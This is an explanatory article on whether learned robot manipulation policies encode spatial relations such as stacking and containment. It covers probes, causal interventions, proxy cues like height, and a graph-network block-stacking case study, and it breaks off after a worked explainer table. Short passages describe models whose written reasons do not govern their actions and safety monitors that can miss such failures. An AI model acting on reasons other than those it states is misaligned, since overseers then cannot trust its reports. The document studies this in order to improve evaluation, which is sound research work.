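# Do learned robot manipulation policies encode interpretable spatial relations?

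## What would it mean for a policy to encode a spatial relation?

A manipulation policy is the part of a robot's software that decides how to move objects. It takes in the robot's observations, often with an instruction, and outputs the next action, such as a small movement of the gripper or a choice of which block to pick up. Engineers can write this software by hand. In task and motion planning, the traditional approach, a person describes the task in symbols. Many of these symbols stand for spatial relations, which are properties that two or more objects have together, such as one block being on another, a bowl being inside a drawer, or a cup being left of a plate. The general relation, on(x, y), is a predicate, and applying it to particular objects gives a ground atom, such as on(bowl, plate). A person can read the file to check whether the planner took the bowl into account.

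Writing these symbolic descriptions is laborious. *Efficient and Interpretable Robot Manipulation with Graph Neural Networks* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dishwasher, where a dish can go in the bottom tray only if that tray is open and the top tray is closed, and in either tray only if it has an empty slot. With a learned policy, engineers don't have to write these rules, because the policy uses a neural network instead of symbols. The network's internal state is a long list of unlabelled numbers, called activations. Experiments can test whether some of them play the same role as a symbol such as on(bowl, plate), though the answer depends a good deal on what "encode" means.

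### Learning from demonstrations

Most of the policies discussed here learn by imitation. A person or a scripted controller performs the task while a computer records pairs of observations and actions. Training then adjusts the network so that it assigns high probability to each recorded action given the observation paired with it. Roboticists call this behaviour cloning.

The training objective does not include spatial relations, so all internal computations that reproduce the demonstrated actions score equally well. If the demonstrator always lifts the top block of a tower, and that block is always the highest object on the table, training does not favor choosing the block by its position in the tower over choosing it by its height.

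Compounding errors also make it harder to interpret the failures of policies trained by imitation. A small error moves the arm into a position that no demonstration covered, where the network does worse and makes further errors. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces this observation to Pomerleau's work of 1988. One standard remedy, DAgger, runs the learned policy, asks the expert for the right action in the states it reached, and trains again on the enlarged data, as *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains. Because errors compound, low error on the demonstrations does not guarantee success once the robot acts for itself, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes of behaviour cloning in general. A robot that knocks over a tower may therefore have encoded the spatial relations correctly but made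 an error in the movement.

### Policies over graphs, policies over images

A graph neural network holds a vector of numbers for each node of a graph and updates it using the vectors of connected nodes. In the policy that Lin and colleagues built, each object and each goal (a place where an object can go) has a node, and every node connects to every other. Each node starts with five numbers: a code for its type, three coordinates, and a flag that marks a goal as filled or an object as in place. The inputs don't include whether one block rests on another, so if the policy encodes this relation, the network has computed it from positions.

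The computation proceeds by message passing. In one update, each node combines its own vector with a summary of its neighbours' vectors. In one of the variants that Lin and colleagues tried, the summary is a plain average:

$$h_i^{(l)} = \sigma\Big(\theta_1 h_i^{(l-1)} + \frac{\theta_2}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} h_j^{(l-1)}\Big)$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector of node $i$ after layer $l$, $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. All nodes use the same weights, so the network accepts any number of objects.

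One update can single out the top block of a tower without computing which block rests on which. Suppose a tower has three blocks at heights 3, 2 and 1, and the weights ignore the goals and give each block its own height minus the average height of the others. The top block gets 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, the middle block gets 0, and the bottom block gets −1.5, which $\sigma$ turns into 0. Only the top block then has a nonzero value.

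The policy's last layer outputs a score for each object and each goal. The policy converts these scores into probabilities, picks the most likely object and the most likely goal, and passes both to a ready-made routine that grasps the object and carries it to the goal.

*Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes the usual form of a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes one or more camera images, an instruction in ordinary language and the robot's joint state as input, and outputs a chunk of several future actions. Most of the network comes from a vision-language model pretrained on images and text from the web, which is then adapted to control using robot demonstrations. This part of the network splits the images and the instruction into tokens, gives each token a vector, and updates the vectors layer by layer through attention, which mixes information between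 tokens using weights that depend on their content. Attention resembles message passing, with tokens in place of the graph network's nodes. But the model isn't given a list of objects, and its tokens are image patches and pieces of text, so it has to infer from pixels that there are blocks and where they are.

Some VLAs output their actions as text, but many recent ones have a separate action expert, a smaller network that generates the movement using the activations of the vision-language part. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) describes two such VLAs that recur in this research, π0.5 from Physical Intelligence and GR00T N1.7 from NVIDIA. Both action experts learn by flow matching. Training blends a demonstrated chunk of actions $x_1$ with a chunk of random noise $x_0$ to get $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, for a random $t$ between 0 and 1,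 and the expert learns to predict the direction $x_1 - x_0$ from the blend. To act, the expert starts from fresh noise and repeatedly moves it a step in the predicted direction until it becomes a usable movement.

In π0.5, an expert of 300 million parameters shares attention layers with a vision-language part about ten times its size, whereas in GR00T N1.7 the expert receives the vision-language part's output through separate cross-attention layers. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a third design, in which the cross-attention layers alternate between image tokens and language tokens. In all three, the expert receives information about the scene and the instruction only through the vision-language part's activations, so any spatial relation that steers the arm has to pass through them.

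### One tower, four claims

Suppose a red block sits on a blue block, which sits on a green block, and a robot lifts the red one. Saying that its policy "encodes" stacking could mean any of the following.

1. The policy behaves as if it tracked what rests on what. In tower after tower, it lifts a block with nothing on it.
2. The relation is decodable. A probe, a small model that researchers train on the activations while leaving the policy unchanged, can predict on(red, blue).
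3. The policy uses the relation. Change the internal record of what rests on what, and the arm goes to a different block, the one that the changed record would call for.
4. A stated rule, such as "it took red because nothing was on red", is a faithful explanation: it names what actually produced the choice.

A policy can behave well without encoding a decodable relation. Suppose a network encodes only the height of each block, and its policy is to lift the highest one. If a yellow block is moved from a blue block to a white block beside it, all three heights stay the same. The activations are therefore also the same, and no probe can detect that on(yellow, blue) has become false. Yet the policy correctly lifts yellow in both scenes, and it never pulls out a covered block, because the highest block cannot have another on top of it. It fails only when the shorter of two towers must be taken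 apart first.

Decodability is a matter of degree. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange et al., 2026), a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, distinguishes information that is merely present from information in a format that later stages could readily use. Its example is the retina, whose signals contain an object's identity, but a simple readout could recover that identity only after much further processing. Similarly, a sufficiently powerful probe can compute on(red, blue) from raw block coordinates by itself, so its success reveals little about the policy.

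A relation may be easy to decode from a policy and still play no part in its choices. A robot policy built from a vision-language model may well retain information about which object is on which from the model's training on captioned pictures, yet choose by height. Language researchers met this problem first. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) found that sentence-processing networks encode properties their task does not need. In synthetic tests, the networks encoded such properties well above chance even when the properties varied as random noise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore urges care over what to conclude from the presence of information in a network.

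The clearest robot case concerns the identity of an object, not a relation. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept simulated scenes fixed and rewrote the instruction to ask for a different visible, reachable object. Across four policies, the arm still went towards the originally named object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, and towards the newly requested one in at most 13%. In the two policies they probed, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a linear probe recovered the new target almost perfectly, though this was easy because it read the tokens of an instruction containing the target's name. Even so, the arm usually went towards the old target when the activations encoded the new one.

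Showing that a policy uses the information in its activations requires intervening on them. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can in principle misrepresent. For example, if a state stands for "nothing is on blue", then producing that state while red is on blue should send the gripper to blue. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains (2026)* reports interventions of this kind, with activations copied from a run in which the robot was to pick up a banana into a run in which it was to pick up an apple. In MolmoBot, one of three VLAs in the study, replacing what the action expert reads at a single layer out of 36 shifted the predicted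 path more than half of the way towards the other object. This is good evidence that the policy uses information about which object to pick up and where it lies, rather than about a relation between objects.

Relations may be harder to detect this way because they don't belong to any single object. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) analyzes a network that classifies whether two faces show the same expression, and attributes "sameness" to two parts of the network acting together. Testing such a claim can involve replacing a whole function, whereas overwriting a few activations might be enough to test a claim about a simple property.

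Now suppose the policy does use stacking, so it identifies which blocks have nothing on them and takes one of those. An observer who has only watched it dismantle single towers writes down the rule "take the highest block". The rule is readable and fits every choice so far, but it misdescribes how the policy chose. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also requires the steps of a faithful explanation to match stages that can be located inside the model.

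A policy can write out its reasons without acting on them. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) studies driving models that write a justification before they act. If the text governs the action, replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" must make the car turn. But the paper points out that a model can generate perfectly consistent text while computing the action without using that text. In a comparison of two training stages of one driving model on 200 samples, further training often improved the predicted path even where the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. The sample is small and the study covers driving rather than manipulation, but the same concern applies to robot arms. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) notes that a readable waypoint in a robot's plan may have almost no effect on the motion that follows, and tests for this by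 erasing the plan and comparing success rates.

### What hangs on the difference

Knowing whether a policy encodes a relation is most immediately useful for predicting what it will do when the scene changes. If the whole tower is moved a few centimetres, on(red, blue) is still true, so a policy that acts on the relation should still choose red, whereas one that has tied its action to a familiar position may not. Kadam and Parsa report that OpenVLA and π0, two VLAs with success rates above 90% on the standard simulated benchmark LIBERO, fell to 0% in a variant that moved objects slightly from their training positions. This shows that success in familiar scenes is a poor guide to what a policy relies on, though it does not prove that these models lack relations, since the reach itself may have failed.

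A safety monitor might read on(red, blue) from the policy's activations and raise an alarm if the robot is about to misjudge the tower. If the policy does not use that information to choose its actions, the reading can be correct even as the arm pulls out the blue block. A monitor that reads only the robot's written plan would likewise miss failures to carry out that plan. *Do What You Say* (2025), which proposes checking actions against the plan while the robot runs, attributes most task failures in its reasoning VLA to the action-generating part not carrying out the plan.

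When a robot wrongly pulls the blue block out from under the red one, the right repair depends on whether the policy misrepresented the scene or misused a correct representation. Baker and colleagues illustrate this distinction with a person in prism glasses who reaches to the wrong side of an object although the information about its location is largely intact. If the robot's activations represented the blue block as uncovered, the fault lies in perception, and better camera views might fix it. If they represented the red block as on top of the blue one and the arm reached for blue anyway, more camera views won't help. The engineer should then examine how the action expert uses this information, or whether the demonstrations ever required it to use the relation.

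## Which simpler cues can pass for stacking, containment and ordering?

Training on demonstrations favours learning a spatial relation only where no simpler cue leads to the same actions. Height, absolute position and visibility are simpler cues, and each coincides with some relation in common training scenes. To distinguish a relation from such a cue, researchers need a definition of the relation that a computer can check from the objects' shapes and positions. They also need a minimal pair, meaning two scenes that differ in the relation but match on the cue.

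### Stacking and height

Take objects with flat tops and bottoms, such as blocks. Let $z_a$ be the height of the centre of object $a$ above the table, and $h_a$ the distance from its bottom to its top. The gap between the bottom of $a$ and the top of $b$ is then

$$g(a,b) = \left(z_a - \tfrac{h_a}{2}\right) - \left(z_b + \tfrac{h_b}{2}\right)$$

The relation above(a, b) holds if a and b overlap when seen from overhead and the gap from the top of b to the bottom of a is zero or more. The relation on(a, b) holds if they overlap and that gap is within a millimetre of zero. In a tower with red on blue and blue on green, red is above both blue and green but on only blue. A bowl that the gripper carries over a plate is briefly above the plate without being on it.

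*Commonsense Spatial Reasoning for Visually Intelligent Agents* (2021) defines "on top of" as above plus touching. *iGibson 2.0* (2021), which describes a simulator for household tasks, adds that the lower object must not also extend over the upper one. Without this condition, a mug standing inside a cupboard would count as on top of the cupboard.

Now take five cubes with 4 cm sides, in two towers 20 cm apart.

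| Block | Tower | Height of centre | What rests on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Left | 10 cm | Nothing |
| Blue | Left | 6 cm | Red |
| Green | Left | 2 cm | Blue |
| Yellow | Right | 6 cm | Nothing |
| White | Right | 2 cm | Yellow |

A policy that always takes the highest block starts with red. Blue and yellow are now level, and either will do, since neither has anything on it. Green and white come last. The policy never pulls out a covered block, because if $a$ rests on $b$, the gap is zero and

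$$z_a - z_b = \frac{h_a + h_b}{2} > 0$$

A covered block always has a higher block on top of it, so the highest block is never covered. The policy can identify the highest block from the five heights alone, without representing on(yellow, white). That relation also depends on horizontal positions, because the heights don't determine whether yellow rests on white or on green.

The argument works for blocks of any size, but height is even more informative when the blocks are equal. If each block is 4 cm tall, the centres of the first, second and third blocks in a stack are at 2, 6 and 10 cm, so a network could work out how many blocks lie beneath a block from the height of its centre. It could not do this with mixed sizes, because a 12 cm block standing alone also has its centre at 6 cm.

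Lin and colleagues describe their stacking tasks in terms of height. The robot should take the highest block and fill the lowest empty goal. Demonstrations of this rule don't separate on(x, y) from height.

A minimal pair for stacking should keep the heights fixed but change which block has to move. In the first scene, the blue and white blocks are on the table, yellow is on blue, and red is on white. To fetch blue, the robot has to move yellow first. The second scene swaps yellow and red, so the robot has to move red first. Each block is at the same height in both scenes, so a policy that uses only height has no basis for changing its choice and gets at most one scene right.

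If the gripper reaches for yellow in one scene and red in the other, across many positions and colours, that is evidence that the policy encodes the relation. Reaching for the same block in both scenes, or for a taller tower elsewhere on the table, is evidence against it. The experimenter should record which block the gripper approaches first, because a fumbled grasp is not evidence either way. The robot should also be able to fetch blue when nothing covers it, since otherwise it may not be following the instruction.

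A policy could still pass this test by removing whatever is above the blue object, whether or not the two touch. A variant of the test can distinguish "on" from "above" by replacing the blue object with a 2 cm blue slab under a small bridge. The bridge has a deck 1 cm thick and leaves a 1 cm gap above the slab, so the yellow object stands on it at the same height as before. The robot can now slide the slab out without first lifting the yellow object, which it had to do when yellow rested on blue.

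*Rel3D* (Goyal, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tests image recognition rather than robots, using nearly 5,000 minimal pairs of computer-generated scenes. Crowd workers arranged two objects to make a relation true, then moved or rotated one of them just enough to make it false. A model that received only the names of the objects and the relation scored 50%, which is chance, because the relation was true in one scene of each pair and false in the other. A model that received the relation and the rectangles around the two objects in the image scored 74.1%, slightly better than four networks that also received the image. People scored 94.3%.

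A minimal pair rules out only the cues that are the same in both scenes. Moving an object to break a relation also moves its rectangle, so that cue was not ruled out. A robot test should include control scenes in which the cue changes but the relation doesn't. In the stacking test, the experimenter could raise the white block and the red one on a thick board. Red would then be the highest block, but yellow would still be the one that has to come off blue.

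### Containment, position and visibility

A block lying in a bowl is not on the bowl by the definition above, because its bottom is well below the rim, so containment needs its own test. *ToolTango* (2022) marks out a region within each container and counts an object as inside if its centre lies in that region. *iGibson 2.0* and the larger benchmark *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024) draw lines through the object's centre of mass and count the object as inside if two lines at right angles each hit the container in both directions. For a block in a bowl, two horizontal lines each meet the wall on both sides. Both tests depend on the object's centre, so a long spoon standing in a mug can fail them if its centre is above the rim.

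Height is a poor guide to which object to move first when one is inside another. Suppose a bowl is 8 cm tall with a floor 1 cm thick, and a 3 cm cube lies in it. The cube's centre is at a height of 2.5 cm and the bowl's is at 4 cm. If the robot has to put the two away separately, it should take the cube out first, but a policy that picks the object with the highest centre will lift the bowl with the cube still in it.

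If the bowl is instead upside down over the cube, the bowl has to move first. The bowl is the higher object in both scenes, so the height rule gives the right order in only one of them. The test with the two lines counts the cube as inside the bowl in both scenes, so containment alone doesn't determine the order either. The policy also needs to register which way the bowl opens. It could pass by using only the bowl's orientation, so the evaluation should include upright bowls with the cube beside them, where either object can move first.

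Absolute position is probably the most common cue that can pass for containment. In all ten simulated tasks of LIBERO-Spatial, the robot has to put a black bowl on a plate. The instruction identifies the bowl by a spatial relation, such as being in the top drawer of the cabinet or next to the ramekin. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* that everything except the two black bowls starts in the same place in all ten tasks. "In the top drawer" therefore always refers to the same spot, so a policy can treat the phrase as a name for that spot.

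Policies do rely on absolute position. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that when experimenters moved the target object even slightly, the arm still headed for the object's training position. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), π0 never grasped and delivered a bowl from any of six new positions, 22.5 to 47.5 cm from the training position. The newer π0.5 succeeded in 90% of trials at one position 26.5 cm away, but in none at 47.5 cm. *Direct Action-Head Injection of A Grounded 3D Point* (2026) reports success rates of 47.0% for π0.5 and 28.1% for GR00T N1.6 when objects change position. These results show that the policies often failed to follow a single object to a new place. They don't show whether the same policies represent containment, but any test of containment has to rule out absolute position as a cue.

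Being partly hidden can pass for being inside, because the rim of a bowl hides part of whatever is in it. But a bowl or a box also hides part of whatever is behind it, so this cue alone doesn't distinguish "inside" from "behind".

A pair of scenes can test whether a policy relies on absolute position or visibility instead of containment. In the first, two identical cubes sit on a table, one in a thin-bottomed bowl and the other behind a box, so that the camera sees about half of each. The second scene swaps the bowl and the box but keeps each cube's position and visibility the same. The policy is asked for the cube in the bowl both times, so the correct answer changes. If the gripper switches to the other cube, that is evidence for containment. If it keeps going to the same place, the policy is probably using absolute position, and if it picks either cube about equally often in both scenes,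 it may be using visibility. Adding a third cube that touches the outside of the bowl would show whether the policy simply takes a cube near the bowl.

### Order in space and in time

An object is second from the left if exactly one other object is to its left, which depends on the whole row and not just on one pair of objects. *Spa-Bench* (2026), a test on real robots, includes instructions that identify objects by this kind of position. It counts a trial as a success if the object in the requested position ends up in a bowl.

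An object's rank in a row can change even if the object doesn't move, because order depends on the other objects too. In a row of four cups at 10, 20, 30 and 40 cm from the left end of a table, the second from the left is at 20 cm. If an experimenter moves the cup at 40 cm to 0 cm, the cup at 10 cm becomes the second from the left. A policy that represents order should now reach for that cup, whereas one that associates "second from the left" with a fixed location will still reach for 20 cm. Experimenters can also keep the scene the same and change the instruction, as *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026) does with familiar layouts.

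A fixed training layout makes this proxy cue very reliable. An example scene file in *LIBERO* (2023) places a cabinet, a bowl and a plate at about −30, 0 and 25 cm along one axis of the table. The simulator varies the cabinet's position by at most 1 cm in each direction along that axis, and the other two by at most 2.5 cm. The order never changes, so "the middle object" is always the one near zero. *RageVLA* (2026) describes a remedy in which training randomizes the position and orientation of every object and fixture, so that a policy can no longer infer where an object is from what it is.

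"Left" also depends on a frame of reference. To someone on the opposite side of the table, the cup that was second from the left is third from the left. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (2024) distinguishes three viewpoints: the camera's, the listener's, and the reference object's. The reference object's viewpoint matters when the object has a front, such as a car or a chair. When Goyal and colleagues asked crowd workers to arrange objects but didn't specify a viewpoint, the workers' choice of frame depended on both the reference object and the preposition.

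A robot may represent order correctly and still reach for the wrong object because it uses a different frame of reference from the one the instruction intends. *Technical Report of RoboSpatial Challenge at CVPR 2026* (2026) found that the vision-language model RoboBrain2.5 tends to answer from the camera's viewpoint where people often mean the object's. Explaining in the prompt how to convert between the two did not reliably fix this. A fair test should name the viewpoint in the instruction. It should also move the camera, because with a fixed camera, left in the image is always the same direction on the table, and the test can't show which of the two the policy uses.

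Object $a$ must move before object $b$ if $b$ can't reach its goal while $a$ stays where it is. In a single tower, this order follows from on(x, y), since each block has to wait for the one on top of it. Sorting the blocks from highest to lowest gives the same sequence, and so does a memorised list of colours if the training towers always have the same arrangement. Rebuilding the tower with the colours in a different order can detect a policy that relies on the list, but not one that relies on height. To detect the height rule, the experimenter can use the bowl and the cube, because the order in which they must move reverses even though the bowl is always higher.

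### Labels with the cues built in

To test whether a relation is decodable, researchers must label whether it holds at each moment of a recording. They usually do this with a program, which may itself use a simpler cue as a proxy for the relation.

Lu and colleagues wrote detector functions that read the state of the LIBERO-Spatial simulator and label 224 statements about objects as true or false. Most are ground atoms such as on(bowl, plate) or inside(bowl, drawer). They discarded any label that was true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of the training frames, because a probe could get these right by always giving the same answer. This removes relations that hardly ever change, but it leaves proxy cues in place. The plate starts in the same place in every task, and the robot has no reason to move it, so on(bowl, plate) becomes true only when the bowl reaches one spot. A probe could therefore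 predict on(bowl, plate) from the bowl's absolute position.

*EmbodimentSemantic* (Jaber, S N and colleagues, 2026) labels the same ten tasks with a different rule, based on the rectangles around two objects in the camera image. If the overlap covers more than 80% of the smaller rectangle and at least one object is a bowl, the rule labels the higher object as on top of the lower one. It does not check for contact, so a bowl that the gripper holds just over the plate can count as on top of it. For the one task with a drawer, an exception changes the label for the bowl and the cabinet to "inside". A probe could therefore learn to predict "inside" partly by recognising the task.

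All remaining pairs get a horizontal relation. The rule picks left or right if the objects are farther apart sideways, and front or behind if they are farther apart in depth. It measures both distances along the simulator's fixed axes, even for images from the moving wrist camera. *RoboSpatial* (Song, Blukis and colleagues, 2024) avoids mixing frames by calculating each relation separately from the viewpoint of the camera, the room and the reference object.

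Rules become less reliable outside a simulator, where exact positions are not available. *Predicting Stable Configurations for Semantic Placement of Novel Objects* (Paxton, Xie and colleagues, 2021) compared rules with a learned classifier on point clouds, which are sets of surface points from a depth camera. The correct labels came from a simulator, where "touching" meant that two surfaces were within 1 mm of each other. Both methods were scored by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is lower when a method reports false relations or misses real ones. For touching, the classifier scored 0.92 and the rules 0.42. For above, the scores were 0.87 and 0.78, and for behind the rules did better. The rules may have done worst on touching because a single camera captures only part of each object and the test depends on a millimetre.

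*Latent Space Planning for Multi-Object Manipulation with Environment-Aware Relational Classifiers* (Huang, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used the same rules for left, right, front, behind, above and below, and took contact directly from the physics simulator. Its graph network, which learned the relations directly, recognised them in simulated scenes with an F1 of 0.97. A version that estimated the objects' positions and orientations and then applied the rules scored 0.90.

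These classifiers could supply labels for "above" and "contact", which together give a label for "on". But Huang and colleagues trained only on box-shaped objects and did not include "inside". In a second training set, the table scenes always began with three boxes in one stack, so the higher of any two boxes was also above the other. The network could learn that a higher object may be off to one side only from the shelf scenes and the results of pushes.

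*Interactive and Incremental Learning of Spatial Object Relations from Human Demonstrations* (Kartmann and Asfour, 2023) describes a robot that learns where to place an object from human demonstrations, such as putting a cup in front of a bottle. The robot stores each relation as a probability distribution over horizontal distance, direction and difference in height. All three are relative to the reference object, so absolute position cannot stand in for the relation, but the model has no separate measure of contact.

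Vision-language models are a less dependable source of labels. The best one that Jaber and colleagues tested, gemini-3.1-pro, reached an F1 of 0.57 against their rule-based labels in simulation. Its output included nearly all the right kinds of relation but often assigned them to the wrong objects. Jaber and colleagues also used it to describe images from a real robot, but did not treat the results as correct labels.

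Researchers can run the labelling program on minimal pairs, scenes that differ only in whether the relation holds, before they train a probe on its output. If the program gives the same label to a bowl resting on a plate and a bowl held just above it, even a perfect probe score would not show that on(bowl, plate) is decodable.

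## What did a block-stacking graph policy learn?

Lin and colleagues wanted a robot to discover the spatial relations of a task from demonstrations, and to explain the trained network's choices. Their policy is a useful test case because it receives exact positions, so if it failed to learn a relation, poor vision can't be the reason. The policy stacks blocks well, even in towers much taller than those in its training data, but we can be much less certain that it learned a relation such as on(x, y). A rule that selects the highest block would also succeed in the stacking tests, and the explanation method identifies which inputs matter, not what the network computes from them.

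### An earlier policy that learned by trial and error

The work builds on *Towards Practical Multi-Object Manipulation using Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Jabri and colleagues, 2019), which trained a graph network to stack blocks without demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, a policy tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Here, a simulated arm received a reward for each 5 cm cube it moved to within 5 cm of the cube's goal position. At each step, the policy set how far to move the gripper and how wide to open its fingers. The graph represented each block as 15 numbers, including its position, orientation and velocity.

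The robot first learned to place one block, then two, and then to build towers of two to six blocks, with the height increasing over training. After 30 million steps, it built six-block towers in 75% of trials. An ordinary network without the graph structure failed to reach six blocks, and the graph network also failed when it trained on six blocks from the start. A policy trained on towers of a given height could often add one more block, but its success rate fell sharply when it had to add more than one.

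Li and colleagues also examined the attention weights, which determine how strongly each block's vector influences another's. The network gave the most weight to the block it was about to place. Among the blocks already in the tower, the weight fell from top to bottom. The researchers speculated that the policy had learned to break the task into smaller problems, each about one block. But the same pattern would appear if attention increased with height or closeness to the gripper. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to vary height and distance separately, or change the weights and see whether the robot acts differently.

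### Learning which block to move and where

Lin and colleagues left the movement itself to a ready-made routine, so their network only has to choose a block and a goal. A scene with $K$ blocks has $K$ goals and therefore $2K$ nodes, each with the five inputs described earlier. A softmax turns the score $v_j$ of each block $j$ into a probability:

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(v_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(v_k)}$$

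A separate softmax does the same for the goals. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's block, plus the same quantity for the expert's goal. It has no term for relations between blocks. If the policy gives the expert's block a probability of 0.9 and the expert's goal 0.5, the loss is 0.11 + 0.69 = 0.80.

The researchers compared four architectures, which differ in how a node combines its neighbours' vectors:

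- GraphSage takes a plain average.
- The graph convolutional network (GCN) takes a sum, weighted by a number attached to each edge.
- The attention network learns how much weight each neighbour should get.
- The gated network passes the neighbours' sum through a gated recurrent unit, a component from sequence models that controls how much of a node's old vector survives the update.

All four have three layers of 64 units.

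The study exists in two versions with different training data. In the longer paper, the policies learned from 600 choices across 150 demonstrations of stacking three, four or five blocks. In the shorter version, for a 2021 NeurIPS workshop, Lin and colleagues used only 20 demonstrations of an expert packing three or four blocks into a box or unpacking them.

### How far the policies generalised

In the main test, the robot had to take down a tower and rebuild it upside down elsewhere. The policies trained on three to five blocks succeeded with nine blocks at rates between 0.85 and 1.0, depending on the architecture. The researchers also trained policies by reinforcement learning, using the same ready-made movements. On three-block towers, the success rates were 0.45 for an ordinary network, 0.57 for a graph network, and 0.67 for a graph network trained with Li and colleagues' growing towers.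 These policies had 2,000 interactions for each tower size and had to find a workable order without an expert. The comparison shows how much a few demonstrations help, but gives little evidence of what reinforcement learning could achieve with more practice.

The policies trained on 20 box-packing demonstrations also had to solve tasks that they had never seen:

| Architecture | Six-block pyramid | Three stacks of three | Moving blocks between boxes |
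|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| GraphSage | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Attention | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Gated | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

In *One-shot imitation learning with Graph Neural Networks for Pick-and-Place manipulation tasks*, Di Felice, D'Avella and colleagues (2023) report a 75% success rate for Lin and colleagues' approach at stacking 40 blocks, compared with 100% for their own.

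The workshop version also includes a simulated dishwasher. A policy trained on five demonstrations with five plates and five bowls learned to choose actions, such as opening a tray or placing an object, and each object's orientation. With the bowls in the top tray and the plates in the bottom one, it scored 1.00 on the ten objects it had trained with, 0.80 on six and 0.91 on twelve. When everything had to go in the top tray, with bowls on the right and plates on the left, it scored between 0.70 and 0.79.

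On a real arm, the policy in the longer paper succeeded in 80% of runs with three blocks and 60% with four, with five runs of each. Errors came partly from noisy measurements of the blocks' positions. The workshop version reports 400 real movements across towers, pyramids, pairs of stacks and box packing, and a 100% success rate on all four tasks. A separate correctness score was lower for four-block towers (91%) and box packing (80%).

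These are impressive results for so few demonstrations, but the stacking tests don't require a policy to represent which block rests on which. Always moving the highest block to the lowest empty goal works as well for three stacks or 40 blocks as for a single small tower. This rule also builds a pyramid, because it fills every goal in the lower layer first. Mattes, Abdeldayem and colleagues point out in *Object Count Generalization Is an Interface Problem* (2026) that generalising to more objects is easy when a network only selects among scripted movements, because it doesn't have to learn the movements. This also limits the comparison with Li and colleagues, whose policy had to learn to grasp a block and release it without toppling the tower.

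The dishwasher and box tasks are harder to explain by height alone. A plate can't go into a closed tray, however high the plate is. But the policy could learn the order of steps in a demonstration, such as opening the tray before placing the first plate, without representing the tray as an obstacle. Testing it on scenes where the tray is sometimes already open would help show whether it learned the order or the obstacle.

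### How the explainer works

To find out why the policies chose as they did, Lin and colleagues adapted *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019). GNNExplainer explains a single prediction by finding a small part of the graph, and a few of the input features, that are enough to reproduce it. For example, if a model predicts that someone in a social network will like basketball, the explanation might consist of the person's links to several friends who play ball games.

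Ying and colleagues state the aim in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If $Y$ is the prediction, $G_S$ the part of the graph that remains and $X_S$ the features that remain, the method looks for the part that maximises

$$MI(Y,(G_S,X_S)) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G_S, X_S)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The trained network is fixed, so $H(Y)$ doesn't change, and the method only has to minimise the second term.

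The number of possible subgraphs grows exponentially with the number of edges, so Ying and colleagues don't try them all. They give each edge a strength between 0 and 1 and adjust these strengths, together called an edge mask, by gradient descent. Penalties discourage large explanations and strengths far from both 0 and 1. The method then drops the weak edges. A second mask does the same for features.

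Lin and colleagues changed this procedure in several ways. Their policy makes two choices at once, one over all the blocks and one over all the goals, so they kept every node in the graph and removed only edges and features. Removing an edge stops two nodes from exchanging messages. Removing a feature sets it to 0. They also replaced gradient descent with an exhaustive search, which goes as follows:

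1. Run the policy on the full graph and record the probabilities $P^o$ over blocks and $P^g$ over goals.
2. Keep at most $c_E$ edges and at most $c_F$ features, and remove the rest.
3. Run the policy again to get new probabilities, $P^o_S$ and $P^g_S$.
4. Repeat for every permitted combination, and report the one that minimises

$$H(P^o \mid P^o_S) + H(P^g \mid P^g_S)$$

The sum is small when the reduced graph still gives high probability to the original choices. For a scene with three blocks, which has six nodes and 15 edges, the researchers kept three edges and one coordinate. There are 455 ways to choose the edges and three ways to choose the coordinate, which makes 1,365 combinations. The output takes the form "block *i* was chosen because of its relationship with nodes *j*, *k* and *l*; the most important feature was *z*", where *z* is height.

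### A three-block example

A made-up policy shows how such an explanation arises. Red sits on blue and blue sits on green, so their heights are 3, 2 and 1, counted in blocks. To score a block, the policy looks at each other block that shares an edge with it, subtracts that block's height from its own, and adds up the differences. Leave the goals out and let the explainer keep one edge and one feature. The block part of the objective can be computed as $-\sum_k p_k \log q_k$, where $p_k$ is the original probability of block $k$ and $q_k$ is its probability in the reduced graph. With height as the feature, the results are:

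| Edges kept | Scores (red, blue, green) | Probability of red | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3, 0, −3 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| Red–green | 2, 0, −2 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Red–blue | 1, −1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Blue–green | 0, 1, −1 | 0.24 | 1.36 |

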